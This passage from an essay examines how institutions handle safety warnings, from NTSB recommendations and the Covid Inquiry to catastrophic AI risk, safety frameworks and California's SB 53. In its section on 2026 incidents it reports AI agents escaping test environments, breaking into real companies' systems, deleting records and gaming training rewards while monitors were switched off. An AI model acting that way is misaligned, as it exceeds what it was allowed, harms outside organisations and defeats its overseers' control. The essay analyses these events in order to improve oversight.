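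An acceptance rate also counts every recommendation equally. Suppose 82 of 100 recommendations are cheap and would each save one life a year, while the other 18 are expensive and would each save ten. A regulator that adopts only the cheap ones has an acceptance rate of 82 per cent but prevents only 82 of the 262 deaths a year that all 100 would prevent, or 31 per cent.

The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of aircraft around them, several times over two decades, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that the accident would not have happened if the airliner had carried the equipment.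 The NTSB listed "the FAA's failure across multiple organizations to implement previous NTSB recommendations" among the probable causes.

A duty to reply can keep a disagreement public for twenty years without settling it. The Board made urgent recommendations about the airport's airspace that March, and the secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The Board issued 50 more recommendations in January 2026. Six months later, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026), NTSB chair Homendy said that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps.

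### Coroners' reports

Coroners in England and Wales have a similar power over a much wider range of recipients. A coroner who investigates a death and believes that others could die in similar circumstances must report the concern to a person or organisation able to act. The recipient has 56 days to reply, either stating what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or explaining why it proposes to do nothing. The coroner cannot compel the recipient to act, and the rules set no specific penalty for failing to reply.

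Harrison France and colleagues (2023) studied coroners' reports on deaths involving medicines and found that about half of the expected replies were missing from the judiciary's website. Some recipients may have sent replies that were never published, so the actual response rate was probably higher. In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of recipients who had not replied. This gives recipients a reason to reply, but they can stay off the list by sending a letter that commits them to nothing.

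### What the Covid-19 Inquiry asked for

Exercise Alice, the 2016 rehearsal of a coronavirus outbreak, produced 12 actions that officials never assigned to anyone. Hallett's proposals in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* would make that omission harder to repeat. The table compares five of these proposals with the government's position in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025).

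| Hallett's proposal, July 2024 | Government's position, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| An independent statutory body to assess how well the country is prepared | No new body; expert panels with outside chairs, from April 2026 |
| Red teams from outside government to challenge plans | A pilot in autumn 2025, then a team led by the Government Office for Science |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | One in autumn 2025, then a large exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, with no subjects given |
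| Findings within three months of an exercise | Up to 12 months |
| An action plan within six months, stating who will do what | No deadline given |

Hallett called the statutory body the "most important" of her ten recommendations (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). Ministers agreed they needed outside scrutiny to guard against groupthink but thought panels and existing auditors could provide it. One strength of the panels is that the government has promised to publish their conclusions, subject to security, with an account of what it did about them. But they will examine one risk at a time, and the academy that convenes them takes instructions from the Cabinet Office, whose work they will scrutinise. A permanent body with its own legal powers would be harder to neglect than the board that went a year without meeting while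 following up Exercise Cygnus, the influenza rehearsal.

A red team addresses failures to imagine a risk or believe a warning, because its members have no stake in the existing plan. Hallett found that the government's advisers had lacked the freedom to express dissenting views. The planned red team may have more freedom, but departments will decide case by case whether to have it test their plans, and those most confident in a bad plan are the least likely to ask.

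The government has done better on exercises. Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Participants could practise stopping an outbreak early, which they could not do in Cygnus, and the disease was neither influenza nor a coronavirus. Early findings went into the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy in March 2026. Ministers also promised about £1 billion for health protection and new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, according to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

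The full findings are due in winter 2026, more than a year after the third exercise day. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026) records a minister's plan to hold the last phase, on recovery, in summer 2026, and the delay is shorter if counted from then. The improvements to preparedness in England run until 2030, so it is too early to judge whether they work.

### Who decides that a warning has been answered

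In March 2025 Hallett told the minister responsible that she detected "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action" in the government's first response (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, 2025). The Cabinet Office's July update was more specific and gave many dates, but it marked two of her recommendations "closed", including one for a regular report to Parliament. Hallett had wanted that report to list which recommendations the government had accepted or rejected, and to compare the cost of leaving each risk as it is with the cost of reducing it. That comparison would have been close to Learned Hand's, but made in public before a disaster. The government offered an annual statement on risk and resilience instead.

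In the American system, the NTSB, not the recipient, decides whether a response is acceptable. This is a considerable advantage because recipients tend to judge their own responses too favorably. British officials recorded unfinished work on the Cygnus recommendations as complete, and NASA did the same with the shuttle's O-rings.

Publishing progress can partly replace an outside judge. The British government now has a public dashboard, which it updated in November 2026 (Cabinet Office, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations*, 2025). The Scottish Government has promised a "Cold Case" review of old debriefing reports to check whether anyone dealt with them properly (*UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026). Such a review needs no new forecast or research, and it could have found the unassigned actions from Alice before 2020.

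### National assessments of extreme risks

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of that year's defence legislation. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks that could set back human civilisation or cause extinction within 30 years, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. They must report to Congress every ten years. RAND, a research organisation, published the first assessment in October 2024 and concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably increase further over the coming decade.

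An assessment of this kind mainly addresses failures to imagine harms, because it makes someone consider those that no department would otherwise examine. The Act also requires a plan for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it, which could help with failures to act. The Act's main weakness is the ten-year interval between assessments, which suits asteroid risks but is far too long for a new technology. It also doesn't require anyone to publicly accept or refuse each recommendation, as the transport secretary must. Nobody can yet measure the assessment's effect on safety, because it is recent and the harms are rare.

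### Separating the story from the probability

National risk assessors have to decide which disasters to consider and how likely each one is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes giving these jobs to different people. The proposal is meant for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence, but it starts from an existing practice in terrorism insurance. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, although no such attack had ever happened in any city.

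In the proposed procedure, an agency writes an equally specific story about a catastrophe. A separate group of experienced underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The underwriters also revise their estimates in light of real events. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and starts on another. Each round should identify at least one previously unimagined harm.

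In the simplest version of the mathematics, catastrophes of one kind happen λ times a year on average and cost ξ each, so

expected annual loss = λ × ξ

The total is the sum over every kind of catastrophe. An analyst who counts only the kinds that have already happened gives the others a λ of zero. If one of those others had a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would cost $300 billion, the analyst's total would be $600 million a year too low.

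Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the writers and the underwriters should be independent. There are also practical reasons to separate them. Writers who had to defend a probability would be tempted to leave out anything that sounded far-fetched. Underwriters who had written the story might become attached to it, and detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a catastrophe needs five steps and each has an even chance of following the last, the whole sequence has a probability of about 3 per cent, however convincing the story is. Independence also helps when the writers want the story to serve as a warning. An official working on Japan's 2002 earthquake evaluation suggested where to place an old earthquake "as a warning", and a separate group estimating the probability would have had less reason to consider that purpose.

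Even with this separation, somebody still has to judge how many similar stories there could be, because the probability of one detailed story is much lower than the probability of that kind of disaster. Underwriters also learn from past losses, and a new danger has few or none. So far the case for the procedure rests on a mathematical model and an analogy with terrorism insurance, not on a trial. Publishing some stories in full would also be unwise, because they could help an attacker.

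### Confidential reports and protected dissent

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington narrowly missed a mountain. United took the crew's warning seriously and alerted its own pilots to the danger in the approach procedure, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew flew into the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

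The FAA invited pilots and controllers to report near misses, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Its staff remove names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system tells people about near misses they would otherwise never hear of. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not reliably show how often a problem occurs.

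Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who opposed Challenger's last launch, needed a way past his managers to someone who could stop it. Confidentiality would not have helped him, because his managers already knew what he thought. The US State Department has had such a route for its staff since 1971, called the Dissent Channel, which lets them send disagreements about policy to senior leaders. The department should normally give a substantive reply within 60 working days, and its rules forbid retaliation.

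In July 2021 about two dozen staff at the American embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the city might fall soon after American troops left. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that he had read the message and that the department had replied. Kabul fell in mid-August, before the withdrawal was complete. The channel got the warning to Blinken and produced a reply, but it could not ensure that the department did enough in the month before the city fell. In the Challenger case, the launch director's testimony suggests that delivering the warning might have been enough to stop the launch.

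### Completing every procedure and still drifting

The main objection to these arrangements is that an organisation can carry out all of them and still fail to prevent a disaster, as happened with NASA's flight reviews and Britain's pandemic exercises. Completed paperwork can even make matters worse by persuading people that somebody has dealt with the danger, as repeated references to a British contingency plan for SARS may have done. The objection is right about procedures that require only activity, but it is weaker against three features that make inaction visible or harder to sustain.

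One procedure is to give each warning a named owner, who has to explain what happened to it. The actions from Exercise Alice had no such owner. The owner also needs enough authority to get a decision, because a liaison officer who only forwards letters will reply on time but achieve little else. Someone other than the owner should decide when the warning is closed.

Another procedure is a trigger agreed in advance, such as a measurement that someone must explain before an activity can continue. NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings was one, but the manager who imposed it could also waive it. A trigger is much stronger if the person who wants to proceed cannot waive it and if every waiver goes to someone more senior. The Cabinet Office now has internal plans for each catastrophic risk, with "indicative thresholds" for when it should take charge of the response. Security may require keeping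 the plans internal, but the public then cannot tell whether a threshold has been crossed. No trigger will help if there is no sign of the danger before the disaster happens.

The third procedure requires the institution to publish its reason for refusing to act. Wider scrutiny might have exposed the untested assumption behind the FAA analysts' doubts about suicide hijacking. If a reason has to stay secret, an outsider with security clearance can review it. The institution should also set a date to reconsider the reason, since a measure that is too expensive one year may be affordable ten years later. The history of ADS-B In suggests that even these steps will not always be enough, and that a legislature may have to decide after repeated refusals.

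These features also leave open whose warnings an institution must answer. The transport secretary's duty to respond covers warnings from the NTSB, and the 56-day deadline covers those from coroners. The NTSB and coroners usually write after an accident or a death. An outside scientist who warns of a disaster that has never happened has no comparable right to a reply. Extending that right to everybody would swamp some recipients, but a brief check of the sender's expertise and evidence would remove most baseless letters. If 1,000 warnings arrived in a year and each check took half a day, the work would occupy two or three people, which a large agency or company could easily afford.

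## Warnings of catastrophic AI risk and how far they are believed

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause or enable mass death, damage on a national scale or a lasting loss of human control. Some of the people who warn about it run companies whose work they say could cause it. Officials in the White House and Downing Street were discussing the risk by 2023, but it is less clear who believes the warnings.

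### What the warnings claim

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's highest award for research that underlies modern AI, and the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not include a probability, a date, a mechanism or a specific proposal for action.

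In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the three companies did not.

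Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts write with the backing of some 30 governments. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. It does not say which of these mistakes governments should prefer to risk.

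In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, according to the text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

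### What 272 experts estimated

None of these statements gives a probability. The fullest source of probabilities is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, and each expert rated those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would take further precautions, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

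| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no further precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (systems pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without further precautions, and that all 24 still had more than a 5 per cent chance with them. They also thought that developers of general-purpose AI and governments bore the most responsibility for these risks, while users and the public were the most exposed.

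In these figures, a "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or some comparable intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, would count. Reading 21.5 per cent as the chance that AI will kill a million people by 2030 therefore greatly overstates what the figure means. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for the chance of an AI disaster killing about 800 million people by 2030. They also caution that their own percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, that biases may have inflated them, and that different experts may have imagined different precautions.

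Even so, the figures can be inaccurate and still matter. The experts estimated that the precautions reduced the risk from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. If a catastrophe costs only $100 billion, the threshold, that reduction is worth about $10 billion. If the experts overstated the reduction tenfold, it is still worth about $1 billion.

### The case for doubt

In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and suggested that such talk distracted from real problems and helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

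Price, who holds that the worse a disaster would be, the lower the bar for taking warnings of it seriously, replied that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty required. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the scientists warning of it, had given the BBC's Reith Lectures and was hardly a fringe figure. Price conceded that there were major figures on both sides. He also asked why anyone had to choose between present and future harms, since a regulator of AI would need to deal with both.

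His reply is a good answer to people who would drop the subject without looking into it. It does not show that the risk is large, and the editors' point that attention is limited is still fair. Price himself saw an important difference between AI and the shuttle. The engineers who warned about Challenger had designed the joint they expected to fail, while in 2023 nobody had built the kind of AI that people feared. That difference has since narrowed, because many of those who signed in July 2026 work on the systems in question.

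Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more substantial case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took decades to spread. They think adoption is the slow step, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so institutions will have time to adapt. They expect people to keep control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is above zero. They argue that drastic remedies, such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies, could make matters worse by concentrating power and leaving society fragile. They prefer to make society more resilient, which would help against many kinds of harm.

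Their argument contains reasons that other people can check, which the *Nature* editorial mostly lacked. It is also not a case for doing nothing. Its weakest part is the reliance on slow adoption. A company uses its most capable models internally before anyone else adopts them, so a harm that begins in a laboratory would not depend on wider adoption.

Another difficulty is that the warning of extinction from AI is very general. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes the risk seriously but argues that evidence for one step towards extinction is not evidence for the whole path. The steps might include an initial failure, its spread, failed attempts to stop it and a failed recovery, and each needs its own argument. Many of the proposed scenarios also depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. The warning is therefore less like TEPCO's estimate of a 15.7-metre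 wave than like the warning about "Disease X", which also mainly supports broadly useful precautions.

Experts also disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at about 0.4 per cent. Even the lower figure means a roughly 1 in 250 chance that everyone dies. Most of the dispute about these numbers is therefore about how much to do, and only people who think the probability is practically zero have grounds for ignoring the warning altogether.

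### Why would a company warn about its own product?

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, develops the suspicion that *Nature* had raised. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a better tactic, talking about the end of civilisation while legislators were considering discrimination and deepfakes. Some of them called for a moratorium in March 2023, but none observed it. In a speech that September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

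Kayser-Bril offers no direct evidence of intent, and a warning can be both convenient and true. But the charge does affect how much weight a company's warning should have. Suppose someone starts with a 1 per cent belief in some danger. A disinterested expert who would warn 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 5 per cent of the time if it were not, raises that belief to about 14 per cent. An executive who profits from sounding alarmed might warn 60 per cent of the time even if the danger were imaginary. His or her warning raises it only to

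(0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.99) ≈ 0.013

A recipient who discounts the executives' warnings almost entirely still has to consider those of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and of academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They may have other biases, such as attachment to a view they are known for, but they do not sell AI.

The employees are somewhere in between. They have a financial stake in their companies' success, so a slowdown could cost them money. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording of their statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it was not exactly an act of defiance. The statement is better evidence of what people inside the companies are willing to say than of how large the danger is.

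Test results are more useful than anybody's signature, because outsiders can examine them.

### Models that got out of their tests

In 2026 several organisations found that AI models had entered, or tried to enter, real outside systems during tests. The tests measured how well the models could break into computers, and the testers had usually switched off the safeguards used in the public versions.

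| Organisation | What happened | How the organisation classed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company | A "security incident" in July; a "warning shot" in August |
| Anthropic | In four incidents, models entered outside systems from a test environment mistakenly left online | "Closer to operational failures" in July; misalignment in September |
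| Meta | One model entered another company's systems | A testing partner's error |
| Google | A model entered three companies' systems, and stopped each time after determining that they were real | Not serious enough to announce |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models with permitted internet access targeted real people and organisations, without success | "Unsanctioned agent behaviour" |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 AI agents, copies of models working on separate tasks, took part in the attack. OpenAI did not know that they had breached Hugging Face until a week later. OpenAI (2026) first announced the event on 21 July, under the heading of a security incident during an evaluation. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed it to misaligned behaviour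 as well as weak safeguards, and said that current models could already cause loss-of-control incidents.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of why its models had attacked real targets. At first it thought the models had taken the targets for part of a simulation, as their instructions had implied. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. By September it had gone further, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It regretted having made strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had written. But it found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

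The damage was limited. The OpenAI models obtained some private data, and an Anthropic model deleted records at one company. The incidents were near misses because the same behaviour aimed at a hospital or a bank could have done far more harm, but they did not come close to causing human extinction. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, they are evidence about the early links, since the models did things nobody had asked for and monitoring failed to stop them in time. They provide little evidence about the later links, because engineers regained control once they noticed.

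Google's behaviour counts against the suspicion that these disclosures are also marketing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting of having broken into more companies than OpenAI. But the programmer Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of the incidents, notes that Google knew about its own in July and confirmed them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked, whereas a company that saw such news as good publicity would not have waited.

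Google explained that its model had caused no harm and had stopped. Participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments reasoned similarly when they credited a manager with the success of a mission that luck had saved. Google's model may have stopped because of more than luck. But one of Anthropic's models also stopped when its target turned out to be real, and when researchers reran that test from various points, it continued the attack in most of the other runs. An organisation that records only how an incident ended cannot tell whether the model would reliably stop again.

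### Have AI companies started to drift?

NASA's managers had near misses too, and learned to live with them. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are going the same way. Drawing on Vaughan's account of Challenger, and on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX, they identify four mechanisms:

- Production pressure. Competition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait.
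- False assurance. Each release that goes well makes the next one easier to approve.
- Structural secrecy. What safety staff learn does not reach the people who decide.
- Weak outside oversight. Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

OpenAI's account fits the third of these closely. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the company dealt with an outage the agents had caused, then restarted the tests. The managers handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

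Anthropic also shows evidence of drift. The company had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier reports on its models. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer. Anthropic's conclusion that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment is uncomfortably close to NASA's habit of calling foam strikes "in-family".

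Other evidence points against normalization, which makes people class an anomaly as less serious over time. Both companies instead came to class their incidents as more serious. Anthropic also said the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known problems could be. In February, before any of this was public, it discarded three days of training after seeing a model game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. By contrast, NASA waived its constraint on the O-rings six times in a row.

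Outside oversight is similarly mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a February 2026 report in which Anthropic called one kind of catastrophic risk very low. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A company that invites such a review and lets the reviewer publish it is behaving quite differently from Boeing, whose own staff did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. But the company still decides what reviewers may see. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May.

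In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on many of the same disasters and find similar faults in AI development, including a permanent rush and a tendency to treat good test scores as proof of safety. But they reject the idea of existential risk from AI because they think it distracts from how real systems fail. They think the danger lies in the combination of software, people and incentives. The 2026 incidents give considerable support to this second view. Anthropic thinks its own would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can therefore still accept every criticism of how the companies are run.

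Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of the analogy's limits. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but there is no agreed measure of misalignment. AI companies also talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did. Most importantly, the complete evidence of drift exists only after a disaster, and the evidence available now is consistent with either learning or drift.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases for the quality of the records, which were good because the cases ended in disaster. This creates the same problem as judging an agency by the one warning it missed. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 organisations show all four mechanisms, and that 12 of the 1,000 have a disaster, 10 of them from the 600. Anyone who studied three of the disasters would have a better than even chance of finding the mechanisms in all three. The mechanisms would be a sign of danger,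 since the disaster rate is 1.7 per cent with them and 0.5 per cent without. But more than 98 per cent of the organisations that had them would not have a disaster. A review that Barkett and colleagues cite found evidence of normalization in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare. AI companies therefore probably show some too, but finding it there would be weaker evidence of danger because it is so common.

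They propose telling learning from drift by looking at when a company changes its safety policies. Changes that follow a discovery about safety suggest learning, while loosening the policies after a competitor moves ahead suggests drift. So far the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in August look like learning, but they came just after public embarrassment, when almost any company would tighten its rules. Revisions that either company makes in a quiet year, with a rival in the lead, will be better evidence of whether it is learning or drifting.

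### Which failure this is

Leading scientists have signed published warnings of catastrophic harm from AI since 2023, so institutions cannot excuse inaction by saying that nobody imagined it. The remaining question is whether each institution that received the warnings doubts them, or believes them and has not acted.

The developers have mostly said that they believe the warnings but carry on because of competition. The employees who signed in July acknowledged that no single company could slow down alone without falling behind, and Altman told reporters that pacing development was in everyone's interest. This suggests that the developers' failure is one of action rather than belief. Competition is some excuse for not halting for a long time, because a careful company that stopped might hand the lead to a careless one. It is no excuse for skipping easy precautions, such as running the monitors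 OpenAI already had, which would not have put the company behind its competitors.

The companies' conduct also gives some reason to doubt that they believe the warnings. Someone who expected a serious chance of extinction might be expected to do more than sign a one-sentence statement about it. Another possible explanation is that executives believe the general warning but assume, like the Titanic's officers, that the danger does not apply to them, because their own models have safeguards.

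Governments are harder to classify because their officials take different positions. In a September 2026 statement published through the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three American state laws on AI safety treated the risk of a catastrophe as real and urged the companies to agree on a slower pace. Von der Leyen endorsed the warning in 2023 and then, by Kayser-Bril's account, helped to weaken the law that might have addressed it. He takes this as a sign that the warning was a distraction, but it is equally consistent with a failure to act on the warning.

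Narayanan and Kapoor have not failed in any of these ways. They received the warning, considered it and published reasons for giving it less weight, which anyone can test against events. An official who relies on their argument is in a much better position than one who never answered the warning, provided the official keeps checking whether the argument still holds. The 2026 incidents are a reason to check the part about control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits and monitoring to keep AI under control, but at OpenAI nobody had turned the monitors on.

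## What AI developers and governments must do once warned

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law on catastrophic AI risk. The state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). As of December 2026, developers' main duties are to assess their own models, publish their plans for dealing with danger and report serious harm. Some lawmakers and litigants want to require them to meet a standard of care, pay for any catastrophe or stop building stronger models.

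### Safety frameworks as promises

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which state what abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what precautions it will take if it finds them. The company commits to these precautions before it knows which model will have those abilities, so it has less reason to explain away the danger than managers who are about to launch a model.

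Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) shows that Anthropic was already treating that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden change in advance.

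The doubt is reasonable because a test measures a model that already exists. If each model is slightly more able than the last, the results rise gradually towards the threshold and the company has time to prepare. If ability jumps, the company finds out only after it has trained the model, and perhaps after staff have begun using it. Better tests can also take a long time. Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that AI help did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. They published the trial in February 2026, but the models they tested dated from mid-2025.

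A passed test also leaves some risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model could help design a novel weapon, and that the tests would miss this ability 30 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance is still about 1.6 per cent:

(0.05 × 0.3) ÷ (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95) ≈ 0.016

A harm as large as an engineered pandemic could justify strong safeguards even on a model that has officially passed its safety tests. A developer can leave a margin for error by setting the threshold well below the level it fears, and by testing during training as well as at the end. But the developer writes its own safety commitments, decides whether a model has triggered them, and can revise them later, so outsiders have reason to want them backed by law.

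### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, in 2024 and convened experts to propose another approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed the narrower SB 53 in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish and follow a framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

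The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it, without meaningful human oversight
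- evaded the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions. It must describe its approach, follow it and publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change. The attorney general can therefore seek a penalty from a company that breaks a demanding promise, but not from a competitor that promised little and kept to it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents this approach as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Under it, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The checking is the weaker part, because SB 53 does not require companies to hire outside auditors. Mission Local, which published Pho's article, notes that auditors could examine the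 recent break-ins only because OpenAI gave them access.

A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. However, a model that deceives its developer to escape controls counts even if no harm has occurred, provided it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

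The Hugging Face attack involved the kind of conduct the law lists, but it did far too little harm to count as a catastrophe. A rule that depends mainly on how much harm was done will miss most near misses, which are the incidents a regulator could learn from with the least harm. California says OpenAI has since admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed publicly.

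In August, OpenAI itself asked California for a broader law that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could compromise another organisation's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. California's own recommendations, published on 18 November, include safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to an emergency (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

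Members of the public can also report incidents under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so an outside scientist still has no right to an answer.

### Protection for employees who warn

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

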